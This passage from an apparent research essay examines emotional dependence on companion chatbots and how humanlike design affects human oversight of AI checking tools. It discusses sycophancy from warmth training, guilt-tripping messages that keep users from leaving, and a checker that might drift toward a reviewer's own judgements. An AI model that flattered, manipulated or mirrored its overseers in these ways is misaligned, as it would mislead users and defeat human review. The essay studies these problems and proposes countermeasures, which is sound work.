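The first set of interviews also casts doubt on a common measure of dependence, the number of conversations. Once a friendship with Replika had settled, users sometimes talked to it less often but still valued it. A company that tracked only the number of conversations might conclude that these users were losing interest.

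### Bonds with general-purpose chatbots

People also form bonds with products sold as tools. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviews with 30. Some users of both products found companionship in them, although Replika is marketed for that purpose and ChatGPT mainly for getting things done. According to Harvard D3, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except family, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

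ChatGPT users can also supply much of the humanlike design themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and over 41,000 Reddit posts and comments about companionship with the chatbot. Users wrote instructions for how their companion should behave, partly to preserve its character when OpenAI updated the model. In these cases, a person may become attached first and then make the chatbot more humanlike, whereas critics of humanlike design worry that the design causes the attachment.

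### When a character changes

The best evidence of emotional dependence comes from cases where users lost an AI. In February 2023, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children, Replika removed erotic roleplay worldwide, and companions that had flirted with users the day before began changing the subject.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika in the weeks before and after the update. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, partly because people posted about four times as much overall. The share of posts that were negative is therefore a better measure. It rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas over the same dates a year earlier it had fallen by one. It stayed above its pre-update level for nearly a month.

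Replika's subscribers had lost a feature they had paid for, which might anger customers of any product. To address this objection, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing Replika, a pet and several other things. Users expected to be about as *disappointed* by losing their favourite app or their car as by losing Replika. But they expected to *mourn* Replika more than any of the other products, at 64 on a 100-point scale compared with 47 for a favourite brand. Only the pet scored higher, at 75. The researchers recruited through Replika's official forums with help from the company's chief executive, so these users were probably unusually devoted.

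A later study by De Freitas's team added a second event. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less inclined to flatter. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports the results from 54,861 Reddit posts, covering 30 days on either side of each update:

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
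| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing a companion that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The rise for Replika is more than twice that in the earlier paper, so its size evidently depends on how researchers sort the posts, but both analyses show an increase. Users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else".

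These events are the closest thing in ordinary use to an experiment on design. Users still had a working chatbot, and they complained largely about the change in its manner. This is good evidence that some people depend on a chatbot's humanlike behaviour and not only on its usefulness. It does not show whether the warmth made them dependent or whether people who already wanted a warm companion had chosen one that suited them.

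Replika users may have reacted more strongly for reasons other than greater dependence on a more humanlike product. Replika removed a feature without warning, while OpenAI had announced its new model in advance, and the two products attract different people. De Freitas told Boles that he suspects a combination of users' circumstances, such as having few offline friends, and how companies design the apps.

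When a chatbot's model is replaced, giving the new model the same warmth may not restore users' bond with it. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, OpenAI tried to build GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but people with AI companions said the new ones communicated differently, and some mourned the old model. One woman, who considers herself married to a companion on ChatGPT, was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, proposes studying difficulty in adapting to the loss of one particular AI as a separate problem. It suggests that this difficulty might predict lasting distress better than general reliance on AI does, but stresses that this is a hypothesis and not an established syndrome.

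How users understand the loss may also matter. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, summarises an MIT Media Lab analysis of five online communities, including those for Replika and Character.AI. Many users saw their companion as separate from the company and the model behind it, so they could believe it still existed but the company had trapped or censored it. Users who thought the loss was reversible sometimes got stuck trying to restore the old personality.

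### Leaving an app

Neuroscience News describes a study of hundreds of people's accounts of compulsive chatbot use. The researchers criticise the "guilt-tripping" messages that appear when someone tries to delete an account, which they argue are a deliberate way to feed dependence. A plea to stay can work in a humanlike app but would make little sense from a plain text box, because it works only if the user can imagine the product having feelings to hurt.

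It is unclear how well these messages work, because accounts from people who struggled to leave don't show how many others saw the same message and deleted the app anyway. The tactic also makes usage figures harder to interpret, because a person who stays another ten minutes out of guilt is recorded the same way as one who is enjoying the conversation.

Published figures on companion apps are mostly total user counts, which don't show how long people stay. De Freitas and colleagues list 2.5 million active users for Replika and 28 million for Character.AI. An app could have 2.5 million users because most people stay for years, or because newcomers constantly replace those who quit. Most people assigned to Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial stopped using it once the trial ended, but they had not sought out a companion.

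OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the wider the range of tasks they use it for. This looks like growing reliance, but ChatGPT also became more capable during that time, which would give people good reason to use it more.

To support conclusions about design, a company would have to report how many new users were still active after one, three and six months, how long they talked, and how these numbers differed between more and less humanlike versions of the same product. None of the company figures above includes that comparison. Lindahl notes that chatbot conversations are usually private, so outside researchers have far less data on them than on social media.

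### Is it attachment or addiction?

Researchers also disagree about whether to call the dependence they observe attachment or addiction. Impram, Szabo and colleagues found that the 12 studies they reviewed for *Addictive Behaviors Reports* established neither. As Dolan explains, the team reserves "problematic use" for people who lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite real harm. Talking to a chatbot every night for reassurance would not by itself qualify.

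This is a useful warning against diagnosing people from how much they use or like a product. But the review shows only that these studies fell short, and it covered a small part of the field. The records of the original search were lost, so the reviewers reconstructed their set of studies from published sources and describe it as incomplete. They also included nothing published after 2025, so they left out De Freitas's study of the GPT-5 update.

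The study that Neuroscience News describes reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its researchers found all six standard components of behavioural addiction in users' accounts, including damaged relationships and failed attempts to quit. But they had looked for people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Such accounts can show that severe cases exist, but not how common they are or whether a clinician would agree that the use was addictive.

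The Carnegie Mellon team also thinks the risk is serious enough to look for early warning signs. It is studying court documents from cases in which people blamed chatbots for harm, and simulating long conversations between chatbots and artificial users. The court cases may show how a harmless exchange can escalate, but they include only relationships that ended badly. A pattern found in all of them, such as constant reassurance, might be just as common in relationships that did no harm. In the simulations, the team could vary one feature at a time, which is rarely possible in real conversations, but simulated users may not become attached in the way people do.

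The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Impram's team accepts that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots. De Freitas does call these bonds attachment, but he told Boles that attachment "is not problematic per se". He worries that it leaves people vulnerable to a company's next update.

### Lonely users and humanlike apps

Even complete usage records would leave the cause of dependence uncertain, because people who choose companion apps differ from those who don't. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which Aalto University researchers in Finland found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. In interviews, 18 users of AI companions often said they had turned to one when lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. People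 in those situations might also have become dependent on a less humanlike chatbot.

Users also differ in how they respond to chatbots. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and found that the intimacy they formed in response to loneliness depended on their age and attachment style, meaning their habitual way of relating to people close to them. Dolan describes another study in which people who worried more about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as humanlike. Humanlike design could be riskier for anxious people, or anxious people who are already attached could come to see the chatbot as more humanlike.

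Cause and effect are just as hard to separate for wellbeing. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study led by Yutong Zhang at Stanford University, which found that the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The article presents this as evidence that companions deepen loneliness, but people often confide because they feel bad, and those with few friends have fewer alternatives.

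Companion apps also differ from ordinary assistants in many ways at once. Replika offers a name, a face, memory, affection and a choice of relationship, and its paid features include voice calls. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022) analysed users' accounts of Replika and found that the same features produced both its benefits and its harms. Such accounts cannot show which features a developer could remove to reduce dependence without losing the comfort users get.

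In a randomised experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also spent more time socialising, and some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so relying on a chatbot for everyday tasks may reduce people's contact with each other even when they don't treat the chatbot as a friend. The experiment varied access to AI, not how humanlike it was, but a company could randomise its chatbot's design in the same way.

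## Should oversight tools be less humanlike?

Suppose the pharmacy chain adds an oversight tool, a second AI that reads each of Maya's answers before the customer does. It compares the answer with the pharmacy's records and marks it "safe" or "faulty". A pharmacist makes the final decision, and she can look up the records herself or accept the verdict unchecked. The tool's developers could display the verdicts in a plain column, or they could call the tool Theo, give it a friendly voice and have it ask how the pharmacist's morning is going.

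Over-reliance defeats the purpose of such a tool, because the pharmacist is there to catch errors that both AIs have missed. But nobody seems to have tested humanlike cues over several weeks on people who review AI output. The arguments for and against limits therefore rest on studies of humanlike cues in other settings, and on studies of oversight tools that did not vary how humanlike the tools were.

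### How many errors slip through

Suppose the tool gives 200 verdicts a day and 5% of them, or ten, are wrong. The pharmacist catches every error in the verdicts she checks, and wrong verdicts are as likely to go unchecked as right ones. The share she leaves unchecked follows the earlier curve, rising towards a ceiling A at speed k. With the plain design, A is 30% and k is 0.10 a day, so she eventually misses three errors a day.

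If Theo's manner raises only the speed, to 0.25, the total number of extra errors over all time is

10 × 0.30 × (1/0.10 − 1/0.25) = 18.

If it raises only the ceiling, from 30% to 70%, the number of extra errors climbs towards

10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 4 a day.

| Extra errors that slip through | First week | First 4 weeks | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo raises only the speed | 5 | 16 | 18 |
| Theo raises only the ceiling | 8 | 74 | 1,420 |

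Over a year, a higher speed is a minor cost of introducing the tool, while a higher ceiling is a serious failure.

Speed matters more where reviewers are often new. Each newcomer adds another 18 errors, so a chain that trained 50 reviewers a year would let through 900 extra errors from speed alone. Frequent changes to the tool could have a similar effect. If a new version arrived every 28 days and the pharmacist began each one by checking everything, the faster design would add about 210 errors a year. If she instead carried her old habits over to each new version, speed would make no difference, but she would leave verdicts unchecked before she knew that version's weaknesses.

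The example treats all wrong verdicts alike, but a faulty answer marked "safe" could harm a customer, while a good answer marked "faulty" mostly wastes time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two ways people fail with automated aids: they follow incorrect advice, or they miss problems the aid did not flag. A pharmacist who opens only the answers marked "faulty" will catch every false alarm and miss every faulty answer marked "safe". The pharmacy should therefore measure, for each verdict, how often pharmacists accept it without checking the answer.

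### The case for limits

Reviewers may come to rely on a tool before they have learned where it fails. Suppose a drug-interaction checker has a weakness that makes it miss a dangerous interaction once every 20 days. A pharmacist who checks 70% of its verdicts will catch a miss about every 29 days, while one who checks 30% will catch one about every 67 days and may not see a pattern for half a year.

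This is mainly an argument against cues that raise the ceiling. If Theo's manner raises only the speed, the pharmacist loses very little chance to learn, because she can expect to find 1.0 of these cases in the first four weeks, compared with 1.1 under the plain design.

People seem to gradually become more accepting of what an AI says when it helps them check things. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who discussed possible misinformation with an AI over four weeks. Passive agreement in their conversations rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%. They did not learn to spot misinformation without help. The researchers blame the AI's persuasive approach. A less humanlike tool could also take that approach, so the study is better evidence for the worry about reliance than for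 limits on humanlike design.

Making a tool warm can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, gave five language models, including GPT-4o, extra training on 3,667 chatbot replies. GPT-4o had rewritten these replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged. The researchers then put the same questions to the warm models and the originals:

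| Questions about | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were an average of 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models' rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so the average is the safer figure for ordinary questions. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief with the question, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

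Warmth itself probably caused the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Nearly all the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. Kirk and colleagues' warm and cold versions also scored alike on standard tests, but the warm versions may still have been less accurate in their trial.

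None of the five models was an oversight tool. Other ways of making a model warm may reduce accuracy less, since instructing the models to be warm produced smaller and less consistent losses. The team titled its 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, but now claims only that warmth *can* reduce accuracy.

Even so, the possible harm is large. Warmth training increased errors by an average of 60% across the four sets of questions. If it did the same to the pharmacy's checker, 5% wrong verdicts would become 8%, or 16 a day. With 30% of verdicts unchecked, the pharmacist would miss almost two more errors a day, even without trusting the checker more than before. A developer who wanted a friendly tool could reduce this risk by using an unmodified model for the verdict and a separate one for the greeting.

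The tendency to agree with users is a particular problem in a tool that reviewers can talk to. A pharmacist who types "This one looks fine to me, do you agree?" wants a second opinion, but if she is wrong, a warm model is more likely to confirm her mistake. A tool that only displays verdicts doesn't receive her opinion, so it can't adjust its verdict to match.

### The case against limits

Theo's name and manner might not affect reliance. In the trust game, people risked no more money on the most humanlike chatbot than on the plainest one. Even if a humanlike design raises trust, people may check just as much as before. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that earlier research never directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use, where people can often look up an answer in seconds. If pharmacists accept verdicts because they have 200 to get through, they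 may continue to do so even after a manager forbids first names and cartoon faces.

Removing humanlike cues would not stop reviewers from anthropomorphising an oversight tool, because good work can evidently make even a plain tool seem humanlike. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, compared easy-to-read translations with more faithful ones from a tool that had no face, voice or persona. In the main comparison, 306 people saw the original text beside the translation. With simple stories, they rated the more faithful version higher and credited the tool with more humanlike abilities, such as understanding and planning, when it produced that version.

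Another argument for humanlike design is that conversational language helps people understand. Karami and colleagues include easier access for children, older adults and people with disabilities among the benefits of humanlike behaviour. But a tool can use plain language without a persona: "This answer gives twice the maximum dose" is clear and hardly humanlike. Readers may also miss what an easier text leaves out. In Mao's study, participants rated the two kinds of translation of difficult literary and philosophical texts about equally, even though the easier one had lost more of the original. Someone who reviews AI summaries of long technical documents could have the same difficulty, even with the documents open alongside.

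A strict ban on humanlike wording would also forbid phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which reduced over-reliance in Kim and colleagues' experiment. That result is a good reason not to ban the word "I", but a weak argument for giving the tool a personality, since impersonal expressions of doubt may work about as well.

Less reliance on an oversight tool is not always better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when the other side has not responded. People working alone did worse than the AI on every legal requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted. If a tool is so unpleasant that reviewers ignore it, they lose those gains.

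### Which cues to limit

Emotional language is the humanlike cue with the strongest case for a limit, because warmth can make a model less accurate and, in *The Decision to Verify*, led people to accept more wrong answers. Warmth also adds little to an oversight tool, because people don't use one for comfort. Developers should leave out praise, sympathy, small talk and claims to have feelings. They can keep ordinary politeness, since the evidence concerns added warmth.

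If an oversight tool apologises after a mistake, it may win back the reviewer's trust, as *Almost Human* suggests, without becoming more accurate. It would be more useful to tell the reviewer what went wrong and which other verdicts might contain the same error.

The case for limiting **voice** is weaker. Hearing answers aloud made people rate them as more accurate in Cohn and colleagues' experiments, but nobody had to act on the answers. Text is also easier to check, since a reviewer can reread a verdict and compare it with the record line by line. But some reviewers need speech because they cannot see the screen or have difficulty reading. A sensible compromise is to show text by default and offer speech as an option. Developers could also use the voice to convey doubt, as in Carter and colleagues' periscope experiment.

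Little evidence supports forbidding a name or a face, since neither had much effect in the experiment with financial advisers. Dropping both has almost no downside, so a cautious developer may as well do it, but should not count it as a safety measure.

Reani and colleagues found that, among people who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more humanlike trusted its competence more and saw less risk in its advice. Among people with more financial knowledge, those who found it more humanlike saw more risk. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to test any design on trainees as well as on experienced reviewers.

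There is no real support for banning the word "I", which had little effect in Cohn's experiments. The information in the rest of the sentence matters more to the reviewer. "I checked this against the patient's record" is useful if true but dangerous if false, and changing it to "This was checked" doesn't affect whether the tool did the check.

It is useful for a checker to remember that a pharmacist has corrected the same mistake three times, but remembering her holiday plans is a humanlike cue it does not need. Memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so the evidence that personal memory increases dependence is thin. A greater danger may be that the tool adapts to the reviewer. If it learns that she usually approves borderline answers and begins to mark them "safe", she no longer has an independent check. Developers can avoid this by storing corrections to cases but not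 a profile of the reviewer.

### Changing what the tool shows

Changing what an oversight tool shows reviewers may do more than changing its manner. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an actual oversight tool at Google DeepMind, which checks single sentences from the replies of Gemini, Google's chatbot. For each sentence, the tool searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, reasons about each factual claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as a measure of the tool's confidence.

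On 1,918 sentences, the tool was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the tool was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Sending only those sentences to people was more accurate than using the tool alone.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the tool's output to help with these hard sentences. Nine groups each got a different kind of help and a tenth got none, with about 72 people in each group.

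| What raters saw | Accuracy when the tool was right | Accuracy when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing people the tool's reasoning and verdicts helped them most when the tool was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Showing evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the tool was right without reducing it when the tool was wrong. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" avoided over-reliance but did not help people, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

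*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where an AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong, which is when people most needed to correct it.

The best kind of help may change as reviewers gain experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people without help were much more accurate than before, at 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy on the hard ones, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate than having no help. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, although weaker raters may also have left the pool. Either way, a display that helps in a pharmacy in the first month may no longer help in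 the sixth.

These experiments also show why reviewers leave things unchecked. Raters in the main experiments rated about 14 sentences an hour. At that pace, 200 verdicts would take 14 hours. A pharmacist with the records in front of her would probably be faster, but a tight schedule could easily cause more over-reliance than a friendly voice does.

Sending people only the doubtful cases reduces their workload. In Jain's data, about 15% of cases were doubtful, which would be 29 of the pharmacy's 200 verdicts, or about two hours' work. But nobody examines the rest, and in Jain's data the tool was wrong on about 8% of the sentences it didn't refer to people. A pharmacy using this method would also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

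### Judging first and planting errors

Reviewers can also make their own decision before seeing the tool's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods, known as cognitive forcing, that reduce over-reliance. The pharmacist has to look at the record to decide, so she cannot simply accept the verdict. Recording her first decision also lets researchers measure how often she switches after seeing the verdict.

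If she judged all 200 answers first, the tool would save her hardly any work. She could do this for a random 20 a day instead. The tool should not receive her first judgement, because a model that tends to agree with users might repeat it.

A manager could also plant wrong verdicts in the day's work and record whether the pharmacist catches them, much as airport security projects images of fake weapons onto scans of real luggage. Four planted errors a day would make 20 in a five-day week. A pharmacist who leaves 30% of verdicts unchecked would miss about 6 of the 20, and one who leaves 70% unchecked would miss about 14. One week is usually enough to distinguish these two levels, and several months of results would show whether her reliance had stabilized.

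Planted errors also give the pharmacist feedback that ordinary review rarely provides. In Jones and colleagues' study, students clearly relied less on a bad adviser only after they got such feedback. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious overdoses, pharmacists will learn to look for overdoses and may miss other errors. Before an answer reaches a customer, someone also has to remove any planted errors that nobody caught.

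A pharmacy could use the same method to compare Theo with the plain column. It would randomly assign pharmacists to one or the other and count the planted errors they miss over three months. This would provide the missing evidence on humanlike cues in oversight work, with little extra work for a company that already plants errors.

### What existing rules cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating over-reliance in oversight. *Article 14*, which the European Commission reproduces as amended, covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and law enforcement. Providers must enable the people who oversee these systems to understand their limits, override their output and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. The article does not mention names, voices or personalities.

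*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that requiring awareness of automation bias is not enough, because a company can meet that requirement without reducing the bias. The Act also pays too little attention to design as a cause, and it places the duty of awareness on the company that provides the system, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses it. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator would often need to know the right decision to prove that a reviewer had relied on the system too much.

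These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The Act's separate transparency rules were not delayed, and the law firm Cobalt notes that they have applied since 2 August 2026.

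American and Chinese rules on humanlike AI mostly address emotional dependence. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts some that people use only for particular tasks (Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). Operators must tell users that they are talking to a chatbot and have procedures for users in crisis. Some duties start as late as July 2027, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). In September 2026, the state's governor signed further bills to protect children, which include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and requires regular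 reminders that the user is not talking to a person.

China's measures, which came into force on 15 July 2026, go further by regulating how the AI behaves as well as what users are told. Providers must not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' relationships with other people, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The measures cover services for the public that provide sustained emotional interaction, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the December 2025 draft explicitly excluded companies' internal use. A checking tool for a company's own staff, with no emotional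 role, would therefore probably fall outside both the Californian and the Chinese rules, even if it had a human name.

Developers' policies often favour warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging" and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. However, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o personality update over concerns about sycophancy. A company that builds an oversight tool on a general-purpose model may get this friendly manner without choosing it, and should test whether a more neutral version catches more errors.

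In Europe, more specific requirements could come from harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. The drafters of the unfinished standards could still set a requirement that is easier to test than awareness, such as a limit on the share of planted errors that reviewers miss.
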